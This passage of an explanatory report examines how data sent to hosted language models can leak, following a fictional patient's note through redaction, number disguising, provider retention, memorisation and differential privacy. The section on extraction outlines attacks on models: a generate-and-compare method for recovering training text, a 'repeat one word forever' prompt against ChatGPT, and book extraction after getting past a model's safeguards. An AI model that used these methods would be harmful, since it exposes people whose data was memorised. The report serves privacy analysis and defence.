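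Huang and colleagues suggest a way to make this dependence on the attacker explicit. The organisation simulates an attacker who has a database of possible people and calibrates it on documents where the right person is known. For each new document, the method then gives a list of people that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. If the list for Ruth's note has three names, the clinic should redact more or not send the note. The guarantee covers only the simulated attacker, so the organisation has to calibrate again for a new model or an updated copy of the web.

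### Disguised numbers

Organisations also ask external models about prices, costs and profit margins, which redaction tools leave alone because they don't identify anyone. Several methods therefore disguise the numbers before sending them, and convert the answer back afterwards. The simplest multiplies every amount by one secret number. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets*, give an example of a jacket:

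| | Price | Unit cost | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 104.03 | 90.01 | 13.5% |
| Sent (× about 1.88) | 195.47 | 169.13 | 13.5% |

Multiplying a jacket's price and cost by the same secret number hides its cost from the AI provider, but not its profit margin. The margin is (price − cost) ÷ price, so the secret number cancels out and the provider can still calculate what share of the price is profit.

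Li and colleagues compared this method with three others. The first multiplies each amount by its own secret number. The second replaces the amounts with different ones in the same order, so the largest stays the largest. The third, a published tool called Preempt, adds random noise under *metric differential privacy*, which makes nearby values hard to tell apart but gives less protection the further apart two values are. A disguised price of 100 might then be mistaken for 102, but not for 5,000.

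The assumed attacker is the AI provider, which knows how each method works and what prices and margins are typical for each kind of product, but not the secret numbers. Using the typical figures alone, it could guess 28% of margins to within five percentage points. Seeing one disguised prompt made little difference for three of the four methods, where it could guess between 27% and 33% that closely. With the fourth method, which multiplies every figure by the same number, it could guess all of them that closely.

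Even one prompt could reveal information about unit costs, though. Guesses based on typical figures came within 10% of the true value for 16% of unit costs, and one prompt under Preempt raised that share to between 26% and 38%, depending on the amount of noise. Part of the reason is a flaw in the published code, which picks the range of possible outputs based on the size of the true value. A true value of 99 can come out as 2, but a true value of 100 can't, so a provider that sees a 2 can infer that the true value was below 100. The formal guarantee therefore doesn't hold across the boundaries between ranges.

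### Sixteen prompts about the same numbers

A firm usually asks more than one question. It may want a quote one week and a review of its margins the next, and the provider can see that both prompts come from the same account. Li and colleagues had each of 60 firms ask 16 questions involving the same product, with a new secret disguise each time. The table shows how often the attacker then got the margin and the cost right. Guessing from typical figures alone would have got 20% of these margins and 15% of these costs right.

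| Disguise, new for each prompt | Margin, 1 prompt | Margin, 16 prompts | Cost, 1 prompt | Cost, 16 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One secret number for all amounts | 100% | 100% | 27.8% | 68.9% |
| A secret number for each amount | 17.8% | 33.9% | 18.9% | 57.2% |
| Different amounts in the same order | 25.0% | 59.4% | 20.6% | 26.7% |

Preempt also leaked more over time. With its lightest noise (ε = 2), the share of margins the attacker recovered rose from 18.9% to 51.1%.

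A new disguise each time sounds safer than reusing an old one, but here it is worse. Suppose the provider knows that the secret multiplier always lies between 0.1 and 10. If it sees a cost of 169.13, the true cost must be between a tenth of that and ten times that. Three prompts about the same jacket, each with a new multiplier, might go like this:

| Prompt | Cost shown | True cost must be between |
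|---|---|---|
| 1 | 169.13 | 16.91 and 1,691.30 |
| 2 | 720.08 | 72.01 and 7,200.80 |
| 3 | 12.00 | 1.20 and 120.00 |

Only values between 72.01 and 120.00 fit all three disguised figures, and the true cost is 90.01. If the firm had reused its first multiplier, the provider would have seen 169.13 three times and learned nothing new from the second and third.

The range shrinks unusually fast here because these multipliers are far apart, but closer multipliers would shrink it too. Li and colleagues draw the multipliers at random, evenly on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, n draws leave on average 2/(n+1) of the range uncovered at the two ends, and the uncovered part is the attacker's remaining uncertainty. With one prompt, the highest possible cost is 100 times the lowest. After 16 prompts, it is typically about 1.7 times the lowest, and an attacker who knows what such jackets usually cost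 can narrow the range further.

The reason is similar for the method that keeps amounts in order. In Li and colleagues' version, the disguised amount depends partly on where the true amount falls on a fixed public scale, so each new disguise gives another rough estimate of that position. Sixteen fresh disguises raised an attacker's success on margins by 30 percentage points, while using one disguise sixteen times raised the same attacker's success by less than one point. If the replacement amounts depended only on the order, fresh disguises would reveal only the order, however many prompts the firm sent.

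If a firm reuses the same disguise, the provider learns only what one disguised copy reveals, which can still be too much. A firm that multiplies all its figures by the same number reveals its margins in the first prompt. Preempt adds new noise every time, and privacy budgets add up over repeated releases. Li and colleagues therefore suggest storing the first noisy value and sending it again, though they haven't tested this. The opposite advice applies to pseudonyms, because reusing the same code in two files lets an attacker join them. In this study the provider could already join the prompts because they came from one account.

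All the firms were synthetic, because real firms don't publish their unit costs and nobody could have checked the attacker's answers. Li and colleagues generated 300 firms in six trades, with margins based on US tax statistics and prices based on their own assumptions. The percentages could be quite different for real firms, particularly those with unusual margins. The test also assumed the attacker could match each figure in a prompt to its product, which made the attack easier. But the results held up when the researchers changed the assumptions behind the firms, and mostly held up when prices and costs drifted by up to 5% between prompts. The argument about multipliers is arithmetic, so it doesn't depend on the firms.

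### The cost of removing more

*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) measures what is lost when more of the text is removed or blurred. It uses 53 of the real Anthropic interviews for which an agent had already narrowed the speaker down to one person or a small group. The paper's system, AURA, uses an LLM with web search to find the details that could identify each speaker. It then masks those passages, writes several possible replacements for each, and keeps the version that reveals least.

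The table shows how many speakers a web-search agent could still identify, using the strongest of the three attackers. It also shows how much useful detail remained, measured as the share left of 4,758 pairings between a fact about a speaker and something that speaker said.

| Method | Identified (of 53) | Useful detail left |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 40 | 95.6% |
| Asking an LLM once, with detailed instructions | 33 | 96.5% |
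| Asking an LLM once, with a short instruction | 18 | 87.0% |
| Repeated guessing and rewriting by an LLM | 12 | 66.3% |
| AURA (best version for detail) | 7 | 76.1% |
| Rewriting with differential privacy, ε = 140 | 10 | 59.3% |
| Rewriting with differential privacy, ε = 10 | 0 | 0.0% |

AURA kept more detail than repeated rewriting and also hid more people, so some methods lose more detail than necessary. But no method in the table kept nearly all the detail while hiding nearly everyone. Xin and colleagues found the same tradeoff with the exam questions. An LLM answered 69% of them correctly with the full patient description and 67% after the Azure tool, which had left most of the information in. With descriptions generated under differential privacy, it answered about 42% correctly, slightly worse than with no description (44%).

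How much useful information the clinic loses through redaction depends on its question. It wants to know why patients miss appointments, so it can delete Ruth's bees, the ladder and the chapel from her note without losing anything relevant. The bus is the reason she missed her review, but it is also a clue to where she lives. If the clinic wrote "transport problem" instead, the model could not detect that patients along one bus route all stopped coming in the same month.

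## What a hosted model keeps: logs, training and memorisation

Redaction and disguised numbers change data before it leaves the clinic. After that, the provider decides what happens to it. Suppose the clinic sends Ruth Odell's note with only her name removed. The external model processes the note to write an answer. The provider may store a copy, and may later train a model on it. Processing, storage and training are separate steps, though people often assume that a model learns whatever anyone types into it.

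Answering a prompt does not change the model's weights. Ruth's note influences the reply to the prompt that contains it, but a stranger who asks the same model about beekeepers a minute later gets an answer from the same weights. When a chatbot seems to remember an earlier conversation, the application has stored the old text and added it to the new prompt. So Ruth's neighbours can't get her note by questioning the model unless an application looks it up for them or somebody has trained a model on it.

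### How long providers keep prompts

The clinic's staff could reach an external model through a personal account, a business subscription or an *application programming interface* (API), which lets the clinic's own software send prompts directly. The terms differ more between these kinds of account than between companies. The table gives the standard terms in late 2026, except for Google's API, where the terms are from 2024 and 2025.

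| Account | Does the provider train on the content? | How long does the provider keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| Personal ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Yes, unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Not by default | As long as the customer's administrator chooses |
| OpenAI API | Not by default | Up to 30 days in logs for detecting abuse |
| Personal Claude (Anthropic) | If the user allows it | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days; up to 5 years in training data |
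| Claude for Work | Not by default | Until the customer deletes it, then up to 30 days |
| Anthropic API | Not by default | 30 days for the newest models; less for others |
| Personal Gemini (Google) | Yes, unless the user turns this off | At least 72 hours; up to 3 years if a reviewer has read it |
| Google API | Free use: yes. Paid use: no | Free use: no stated limit. Paid use: briefly |

The clinic has least control over staff's personal accounts, which a receptionist in a hurry might well use. OpenAI trains on chats from its Free, Plus and Pro plans by default, according to its *What if I want to keep my history on*. It also lets authorised staff and contractors read personal chats to investigate abuse, give support, handle legal matters and, unless the user has opted out, improve its models. Once Google's reviewers have read a chat, Google keeps it for three years, separately from the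 user's account, so deleting the chat doesn't remove it (Google, 2025). Terms.law (2026) found the same period in force in June 2026.

Data sent through a free API can be as exposed as data entered in a personal account. Google warns in its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) that reviewers may read what users send to the free service, and tells them not to submit personal information. It promises not to use paying customers' prompts to improve its products.

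Clicking a feedback button can also override the standard terms. If a doctor with a business account clicks thumbs-down on an answer about Ruth, Anthropic may train on the exchange, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*. Anthropic keeps data attached to feedback for five years. On a personal ChatGPT account, a click can let OpenAI train on the whole conversation even if the user has opted out, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*.

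Anthropic gives differing accounts of how long its API keeps conversations. In *API and data retention*, current in December 2026, it promises not to retain them by default, except those with its newest models. In the older *How long do you store my organization's data?*, it promises to delete them within 30 days. The clinic would be wise to assume 30 days' retention unless its contract is more specific.

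If the clinic sends 200 notes every working day and the provider keeps each for 30 days, an intruder who copies the logs gets about 4,200 notes.

### What zero retention leaves out

Under *zero data retention*, a provider stores neither prompts nor answers once it has replied. OpenAI and Anthropic grant it only to customers they approve, and it covers less than the name suggests.

Some features can't work without storage. OpenAI excludes uploaded files, queued batches of prompts and fine-tuning jobs from zero retention. Anthropic also excludes files and batches, but its API usually doesn't stop customers with zero retention from using them. If the clinic uploads its 4,000 patients' notes as a file, the provider keeps a copy until somebody deletes it or it reaches an expiry date that the clinic has set. Anthropic has a separate arrangement for data covered by HIPAA, the US health-privacy law.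 Under this arrangement, Anthropic may store data with stricter safeguards, and the API rejects most requests that use an excluded feature. Anthropic still tells these customers not to put patient details in the template that fixes the format of an answer, because it caches templates separately with weaker protection.

Suspected abuse is another exception. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a conversation, the company may keep it for up to two years, even if the customer has zero retention. OpenAI may withdraw zero retention from particular customers, after written notice, to investigate or prevent severe risks. It can then keep what its classifiers flag and have people read it. A filter could plausibly wrongly flag a doctor's note about an overdose, which is among the most sensitive things the clinic holds.

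Since releasing Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days' retention for its most capable models, listed in *Covered Models*, arguing that some misuse shows up only across many requests. Many regulated firms objected. Anthropic's answer, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, is to let customers keep the logs in their own cloud storage, where Anthropic's software scans them and sends any alerts to the customer. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, published by OpenAI in August 2026, previews a similar system in which OpenAI staff learn only the type and severity of a suspected problem.

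Under either system, the clinic rather than the provider holds the lasting copy of Ruth's note. That protects her from the provider's staff and from most intruders at the provider. But the clinic must then guard another store of sensitive text, and a small clinic may be worse at this than a large technology company.

### A court order and some leaks

Every deletion promise has an exception for legal duties, such as court orders. In 2025, a federal court ordered OpenAI to keep chats that it would normally have deleted. The New York Times and other plaintiffs had requested the order in the copyright case that later led to the handover of 20 million logs. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and ordinary API customers. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, the education version,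 or API customers with zero retention.

OpenAI's obligation to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025. In October the company was still storing some data from April to September, excluding conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI said only a small legal and security team could access the stored data.

If a member of the clinic's staff had pasted Ruth's note into a personal account that June and deleted it the same day, a court order would still have required OpenAI to keep it. The order didn't affect customers with zero retention because OpenAI had no stored data of theirs to preserve. A provider under such an order can therefore more easily keep a promise not to store data than a promise to delete it, although a court could presumably order a provider to start storing data.

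The breaches at DeepSeek and OmniGPT exposed stored messages in bulk. A smaller incident at OpenAI in March 2023 is closer to what many organisations fear, one customer seeing another's data. A bug in an open-source library showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's chats, and may have shown them the first message of a new conversation. OpenAI reported that the bug might also have exposed names, addresses and partial card details for 1.2% of the Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. The leak happened because the application fetched the wrong person's stored data, not because the model had memorised anything.

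Caches can also leak information about prompts. Providers save the intermediate calculations for a prompt's opening to reuse when another prompt starts the same way, and OpenAI may keep them for up to 24 hours. In 2025 Chenchen Gu and colleagues timed replies from commercial APIs and found seven providers, including OpenAI, that shared these caches between customers. An attacker who got an unusually fast reply could infer that someone else had recently sent a prompt with the same opening. But the attacker has to guess that opening first, so this is a poor way to learn what is in Ruth's note.

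### Why models memorise

If a provider or the clinic trains a language model on stored text, that text can affect the model's weights. During training, the model predicts each next word in the text, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct word more likely. Most of what the model learns this way is general, such as that "emphysema" often follows "smoker with", but it can also memorise particular passages.

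A model is more likely to memorise text that is repeated in its training data, because every repeat pushes the weights in the same direction. It is also more likely to memorise rare text. No general pattern predicts that a retired postmistress keeps bees behind the old station, so a model can improve its prediction of that sentence only by learning the sentence itself. *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models* reports that models memorise rare and unique sequences at much higher rates than common text, and can do so without *overfitting*, which means doing much better on the training data than on new data.

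Larger models have more room for such details and may need them. Some theorists argue that when data contains many unusual cases, a model must fit them closely to perform as well as possible on new ones. For example, a diagnostic model that did not fit the one patient with a rare disease in its training data would do worse on the next patient with that disease.

Researchers disagree about whether ordinary precautions against overfitting prevent memorisation. Domingo-Ferrer cites one team that found them insufficient and another that found they could work as well as formal privacy guarantees, with fewer drawbacks. The first team planted random strings in the training data and tried to recover them. Random strings are more unusual than typical records, so this test tends to overstate the risk for those records, though it may be fair for unusual details such as Ruth's bees.

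### Getting training text back out

The basic method for extracting training data from a language model dates from 2021, when Nicholas Carlini and colleagues applied it to OpenAI's GPT-2:

1. The attacker has the model generate a large amount of text.
2. For each passage, the attacker measures how predictable the model finds it, and compares this with how predictable another model finds it.
3. Passages that only the target model finds predictable are probably memorised, and the attacker checks these against the web or other sources.

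Of 1,800 passages checked, 604 were copies of training text, and some included people's contact details. Some of the copied text had appeared in only one document. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues attacked ChatGPT, whose conversational training had seemed to suppress this behaviour. They asked it to repeat a single word forever, and it eventually began producing other text, some of which was training data. They recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages of training data for about $200.

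Later models still reproduce some text at length. In January 2026 Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues reported giving four commercial models the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and repeatedly asking them to continue. They recovered about 77% of the book from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70% from xAI's Grok 3 and 4% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They recovered 96% from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards. Newer models have since replaced all four.

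A famous book is the easiest case for memorisation because copies and quotations are all over the web. A note that a receptionist pasted into a chatbot once would be one short passage among trillions of words, so the book figures are a poor guide to Ruth's risk. The 2021 result is more worrying for her because it included text from single documents, though GPT-2's training data was tiny by today's standards.

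None of these studies recovered one customer's prompts by questioning a model as another customer. This is somewhat reassuring, but outsiders would struggle to find such a leak because they don't know which chats a provider trained on and couldn't tell whether a realistic note about a beekeeping postmistress was real or invented. The provider could check the model's output against its own training data, and a clinic could reasonably ask whether it has. If the provider keeps to its terms, it shouldn't train on a business customer's chats unless the customer has opted in or given feedback.

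### Patients in medical models

An attacker who already has Ruth's record can also test whether a model was trained on it, just as they could test whether it was included in the averages of the HIV patients. This matters most when a hospital has trained the model on patients with one disease.

Until recently, researchers mostly reported how well such attacks worked on average, and the answer was often hardly better than guessing. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, a study published in *Nature* in June, measured the risk for each patient separately. They used seven datasets, including chest X-rays, mammograms, electrocardiograms and emergency-department records, and followed the same procedure for each:

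1. They trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients.
2. For every record, they noted how confident each model was in the correct answer, such as "pneumonia". They compared the models that had trained on the record with those that hadn't.
3. From the gap between the two groups, they calculated how easily an attacker could tell them apart.
4. They gave each patient the score of their most exposed record, because detecting one record is enough to detect the patient.

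The score is an AUC, as in the location study, and the formula is:

AUC = Φ( (μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁² + σ₀²) )

μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of confidence among models trained on the record, μ₀ and σ₀ are the same for models not trained on it, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Confidence is measured as log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), which spreads out values close to 100%.

Suppose that models trained on Ruth's X-ray give her diagnosis a probability of about 95% (log-odds 3.0) and models that weren't give it about 88% (log-odds 2.0), with a standard deviation of 0.3 in both groups. The gap is 1.0, the square root of the summed variances is 0.42, and the score is 0.99. If another patient's log-odds shift by 0.05, the score is 0.55. An average over thousands of patients like the second would hide Ruth's high score.

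Across all records, the attack was barely better than guessing, but in every dataset it was nearly perfect for a small group of patients. Knolle told Physics World that privacy that only works on average "has little meaning."

The patients at highest risk were often from groups with few members in the data. In the emergency records, patients on Medicaid, the US insurance scheme for people on low incomes, were more than twice as common among the most exposed 1% of records as in the whole dataset. Among mammograms, those with findings that suggested cancer were about thirteen times as common in the most exposed 1%, although the models predicted only breast density. The census attack also worked best on people who differed from their neighbours.

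The share of patients with a score of 0.95 or more rose steeply with model size, and again with sharper images. With 16,523 photographs of skin conditions, no patient scored that high under the smallest network. The share was 1 in 10,000 with a bigger network, 1 in 1,000 with a much bigger one, and 1 in 10 when the much bigger one used sharper images. That last version was also much better at diagnosis, so a hospital would have good reason to choose it. It had been pretrained on more than 14 million ordinary images, so the researchers were in effect fine-tuning it.

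### How strong the medical evidence is

Before Knolle and colleagues published their study, Domingo-Ferrer cited a review in which no membership attack met four conditions at once: a model that isn't overfitted, a model accurate enough to be worth attacking, a reliable result and reasonable effort. Their study partly meets these conditions. They took steps against overfitting, and their models performed within a few percentage points of published ones. The attacker needs only a single prediction from the target model.

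But the study didn't show that an attacker with few resources could get reliable results. The near-perfect scores assume an attacker who knows how confident models typically are with and without the record in their training data, which the researchers learned by training 200 models. When they simulated an attack that needed far fewer resources on two public chest X-ray models, using one other public model for comparison, the scores were 0.61 and 0.65 across all records. Even these scores may overstate the attack's success, because the patients in the training data came from different hospitals than the patients who weren't, and telling the hospitals apart would have helped. The study is strong evidence that the information is in some models' predictions, but weaker evidence that a typical attacker could extract it.

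The attack may also work when the attacker holds only part of a patient's record. For the emergency records, the researchers tested an attacker who knew only a patient's age, sex, main complaint and vital signs. The attack generally performed worse, but some patients still had high scores. It did not use names, because the models predicted hospital admission from 64 clinical features.

An attacker who has most of a record can also use membership tests to fill in the rest. If the attacker lacks only Ruth's diagnosis and the clinic uses 25 diagnoses, there are 25 versions of her record to test, and the best guess is the one the test rates most likely to have been in the training data. Domingo-Ferrer points out that guessing a whole record this way is hopeless once it contains 64 bits or more of information, because there are too many possibilities to try.

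That guess might be right even if the model has not memorised the patient's record. A model can predict emphysema for a 74-year-old smoker because it has learned about smokers in general, as with Rick's insurance premium. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) describes tests meant to separate such general knowledge from memory of one patient, and applies them to a public model trained on health records. Prompting the model with only something like a patient's age did not reveal sensitive details, but adding more context could. This is what we would expect if memorised details appear when a prompt is close enough to the original record.

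Memorisation can also harm patients without an attack. According to *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026), including a patient's old records in the training data shifts a model's predictions on that patient's later records, even when their health has changed. If a patient's lungs were clear in the X-rays a model trained on, the model might be more likely to wrongly classify next year's X-ray as clear. Removing the patient's name would not prevent this, because the model recognises something in the images.

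### What fine-tuning does to the clinic's records

Fine-tuning on patient records combines most of the conditions that favour memorisation. Clinical notes contain many details that occur only once, and *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) notes that models trained on small hospital datasets often memorise heavily.

Masking names gives only limited protection when a model is trained on the records. Suppose the clinic fine-tunes a model on rows that identify Ruth Odell only as P-2207, a woman born in 1952 with emphysema who keeps bees. Nobody can ask that model about Ruth by name, but someone could give it the start of her row, with the birth year and the beekeeping, and see how it continues. The unusual details that identify Ruth to her neighbours are also the ones a model is most likely to memorise. Deleting the beekeeping from the notes before training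 makes her harder to recognise and her row less likely to be memorised.

Totals leave a model much less to memorise. If a model learned word for word that the clinic's 900 smokers miss twice as many follow-ups as its non-smokers, anyone who extracted the sentence would learn a fact about 900 people as a group. Training adds no new danger in that case, but it doesn't remove the dangers that totals already carry. If the clinic trained a model on the 1,000 averages for its 100 HIV patients, anyone who extracted them could run the membership test on averages.

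A fine-tuned model is a kind of aggregate, since its weights come from many records at once, but it is far too detailed to protect those records. The smallest networks in the study by Knolle and colleagues had about 1.5 million weights, and those for electrocardiograms were trained on roughly 9,400 patients, which gives about 160 weights per patient. The clinic's table of missed appointments had one number for every 167 patients. Weights aren't independent averages, so the formula for averages doesn't carry over directly, but the comparison suggests why combining thousands of people in one model doesn't hide them the way combining them in one total does. Training with differential privacy lowered the risk for every patient in the study.

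How much the remaining risk matters depends on who can query the model. A model that a customer fine-tunes through a provider's API is normally available only to that customer's account, so if its only users are three analysts who can already read the records, it can leak little to them. The risk matters more when the clinic connects the model to a public booking assistant, shares it with other clinics, or loses control of an account.

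OpenAI keeps fine-tuning data until the customer deletes it, and under Google's 2024 terms, deleting a tuned model also deletes its training examples. Deleting only the examples would leave whatever the model has memorised in its weights. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* describes the same limit for personal accounts, where withdrawing permission stops future training on a user's data but does not remove it from models already trained. If Ruth asked the clinic to remove her record, it would have to delete the fine-tuned model and train a new one without it.

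## Differential privacy: how it works and what it costs

Coarser dates, larger groups and better redaction make attacks harder, but how much harder depends on what the attacker already knows, which the clinic can't find out. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced in 2006, sets a limit on privacy loss that holds whatever the attacker knows. The noise it requires reduces accuracy only slightly for totals over many people, but greatly for a single prompt.

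### The definition

Take a method M that turns data into a result, such as "count the patients with emphysema and add random noise". M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible results.

- D and D′ differ in one person's data, like the clinic's records with and without Ruth Odell. Either version can be D, so the limit works in both directions.
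- S is any set of results, such as "the published count is above 60".
- Pr is the probability that the result falls in S. All the randomness comes from the noise in M.
- ε is the privacy budget. The factor e^ε (e is about 2.718) is the most by which one person's data can multiply a probability. At ε = 0 the factor is 1, so the result can't depend on anyone's data.
- δ is a small extra allowance for rare cases in which the factor e^ε doesn't hold.

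With δ = 0, the guarantee is called pure differential privacy. A positive δ needs care because it can allow a method that publishes someone's whole record. NIST (2023), in the draft guidelines by Near and Darais, gives the example of a method that does this for one of n people picked at random. It still qualifies if δ is more than 1/n, which is 0.00025 for the clinic. Even δ = 0.00001 would allow a method that publishes each record with that probability, giving about a 4% chance that at least one of the 4,000 records gets out. Sensible methods don't behave like this, but the definition alone doesn't rule it out. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*, a 2022 analysis of the 2020 census, warns that people often misinterpret δ.

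### A count of 57 patients

Suppose 57 of the clinic's patients have emphysema, including Ruth, and the clinic wants to send that count to the external model. One record can change a count by at most 1, and this maximum change is the count's *sensitivity*. *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds* (Pathiraja and Reiter, 2026) describes a standard method that adds noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls off equally on both sides. The distribution's scale is the sensitivity divided by ε, or 1/ε here. At ε = 1, the noise is between −3 and 3 95% of the time, so the clinic might send 59 instead of 57.

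Now suppose an attacker knows every other patient's diagnosis, so the true count must be 57 with Ruth's record or 56 without it. The attacker can compare how likely each is to produce the published figure. The likelihood of noise of size x is proportional to e^(−ε|x|), which at ε = 1 gives:

| Published figure | Relative likelihood if the count is 57 | Relative likelihood if the count is 56 | Ratio |
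|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 0.050 | 0.135 | 0.37 |
| 56.5 | 0.607 | 0.607 | 1 |
| 59 | 0.135 | 0.050 | 2.72 |
| 70 | 0.0000023 | 0.0000008 | 2.72 |

A figure of 70 would be very unlikely either way, but it is no stronger as evidence about Ruth than 59. The ratio stays between 1/e and e for every possible figure.

This ratio limits how much the figure can change the attacker's beliefs. If the attacker thought there was a 10% chance that Ruth's record was in the count, the odds were 1 to 9. After the attacker sees the figure, the odds can be at most 2.72 to 9, or a probability of 23%. The table shows the same calculation for other budgets.

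| ε | Largest factor | Highest belief, starting from 10% | Noise on one count, 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 11% | within 30 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 23% | within 3 |
| 3 | 20 | 69% | within 1 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 99.96% | within 0.3 |
| 25 | 72 billion | practically 100% | within 0.12 |

At ε = 25, the limit allows an attacker to come within one in eight billion of certainty, so it guarantees almost no protection. For this count, the actual protection is just as poor, because anyone can round the published figure to the nearest whole number and get 57. With more complicated methods, real attacks can fall far short of the limit.

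### Side information, later processing and repeated releases

The calculation already assumed an attacker who knew about all the other patients. Someone with an electoral roll, an old patient list or a neighbour's knowledge may start with a different belief about Ruth, but the published figure can still multiply the odds they assign to it by at most e^ε. The clinic therefore doesn't need to guess what other information exists now or will exist in ten years.

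The guarantee also holds whatever people do with the result afterwards. Suppose the external model turns the 59 into a paragraph, the provider logs it, and somebody later trains another model on it. Each step uses only the 59, so it can't reveal more about Ruth than the 59 did. *URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) relies on this to let an LLM write summaries from noisy keyword counts. The protection fails if the same prompt contains Ruth's note, because the model then has another source of information about her.

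Repeated releases use up the privacy budget. If each of two results can multiply the attacker's odds by e^0.1, together they can multiply them by e^0.2. In an example from NIST's draft, ten analyses at ε = 0.1 use a total budget of 1. The clinic has to keep a running total across all providers for as long as it uses the same patients' data, since one attacker might see all the results.

Privacy losses don't add up in this way when the figures describe separate groups. The clinic's table of missed appointments divides patients by age band, sex and smoking status, so each patient is in only one of its 24 groups. If the clinic uses ε = 1 for each group, the total for the whole table is 1, not 24.

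When many figures cover the same people, noise from the normal (Gaussian) distribution is usually better than Laplace noise. With 100 overlapping counts and a total privacy budget of 1, Laplace noise needs a standard deviation of about 141 on each count. Gaussian noise needs about 37 if δ is 0.00001, because its standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of counts. The 2020 census used Gaussian noise, and so does most private model training.

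### How the guarantee answers the earlier attacks

The clinic's two totals for its lung patients, 531 missed appointments with Ruth and 524 without her, showed that she missed seven. To publish such totals with differential privacy, the clinic first caps how much one patient can contribute, say at ten missed appointments. It then adds Laplace noise of scale 10 to each total, which gives each release an ε of 1. The published totals would usually be within 30 of the truth, an error of at most about 6%, but the difference between them would have a standard deviation of 20, which hides Ruth's seven. The two releases have a combined ε of 2.

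An attacker needs many accurate answers to reconstruct the records, but a fixed privacy budget makes each answer less accurate as the number of answers grows. If the attacker asks for 4,000 counts over random subsets of the clinic's patients, a total budget of 1 with δ = 0.00001 requires Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 236 in each answer. Dinur and Nissim's practical attack works only if the errors are small compared with √n, which is about 63 for 4,000 patients.

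The definition of differential privacy directly limits how well a membership test can do. At ε = 1, a test that wrongly flags 6% of outsiders can catch at most about 16% of members. With the exact averages for the 100 HIV patients, a test with the same error rate caught about 94%. But protecting all 1,000 averages at ε = 1 would add noise with a standard deviation of about 118 people to each count, which is too much for the figures to be useful in a group of 100. The calculation is useful even if the clinic never adds noise, because it shows that 1,000 accurate figures about 100 people can't be private.

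### Who adds the noise

The central arrangement, in which the clinic adds noise to its own totals before sending them, is the most accurate because one small amount of noise protects everyone in the total.

In the local arrangement, each person adds noise to their own answer. The simplest version comes from surveys on embarrassing subjects. A patient who is asked whether they have emphysema gives the true answer with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 73% at ε = 1, and the opposite answer otherwise. Even the clinic cannot be sure that a "yes" is true.

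If all 4,000 patients did this, about 1,100 would say yes, and only about 42 of them would have emphysema. The clinic can correct for the known rate of false answers, but its estimate would still have a standard deviation of about 61 around the true count of 57, compared with 1.4 if it added Laplace noise to the total. The local error also grows with the square root of the number of people, while the noise on a single total stays the same size.

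Noise can also go in while someone trains a model. Google researchers introduced the usual method in 2016, and it repeats these steps:

1. The training program picks a random batch of records.
2. For each record separately, it calculates the *gradient*, the change to the model's weights that would improve the model's answer on that record.
3. It *clips* each gradient, scaling down any that is longer than a fixed limit. If the limit is 1 and Ruth's unusual record produces a gradient of length 8, the program divides hers by 8.
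4. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds Gaussian noise in proportion to the limit.
5. It updates the weights with the noisy average, and adds the step's cost to the running budget.

Clipping limits how much one record can influence a training step, as the cap on missed appointments did for totals, and the noise hides the rest of its influence. Clipping tends to reduce the influence of unusual records most, and these are the records a model is most likely to memorise. That protects Ruth, but it can also make the model worse at diagnosing patients like her.

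The training program needs the raw records to do any of this. So if the provider runs the training, the guarantee limits what people can learn by querying the finished model but does not protect the uploaded files.

### What noise costs in training and synthetic data

In a University of Washington post, Amazon researchers report training a small network to recognise handwritten letters. The network was 90% accurate without differential privacy, 82% at ε = 3 and 78% at ε = 1.5. The researchers expect a smaller drop in accuracy when private records are used only to fine-tune a large model pretrained on public data. In their experiments, an attack recovered nearly all of another participant's training images from the shared updates of a jointly trained model, but it recovered nothing meaningful when the updates carried noise at ε = 1.5.

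Another use is *synthetic data*, invented records with the same general patterns as the real ones. Golob and colleagues ran their attacks on six differentially private methods for generating tables, with budgets (ε) from 0.1 to 1,000. The attacker's success rose steadily up to an ε of about 10, then levelled off. Raising the budget another hundredfold added about one percentage point for most methods and at most 3.5. Golob and colleagues attribute the plateau to the methods, which can represent only fairly simple patterns regardless of the noise. Attacks on a method that could copy more detail might keep improving past ε = 10.

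Differential privacy degrades text more. Xin and colleagues used it when they trained a language model on patient descriptions and generated synthetic versions, which were no help with the exam questions. An LLM judge also rated the text's quality 36% lower. Without differential privacy, the synthetic text was more useful, but an attacker could still recover 48% of the information.

### Why a single prompt is so hard to protect

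If the clinic wants advice about Ruth alone, no other patients' data can hide hers. Differential privacy would require her note and any other patient's note to be nearly equally likely to produce any given prompt. A prompt generated this way can't give the model much information about Ruth.

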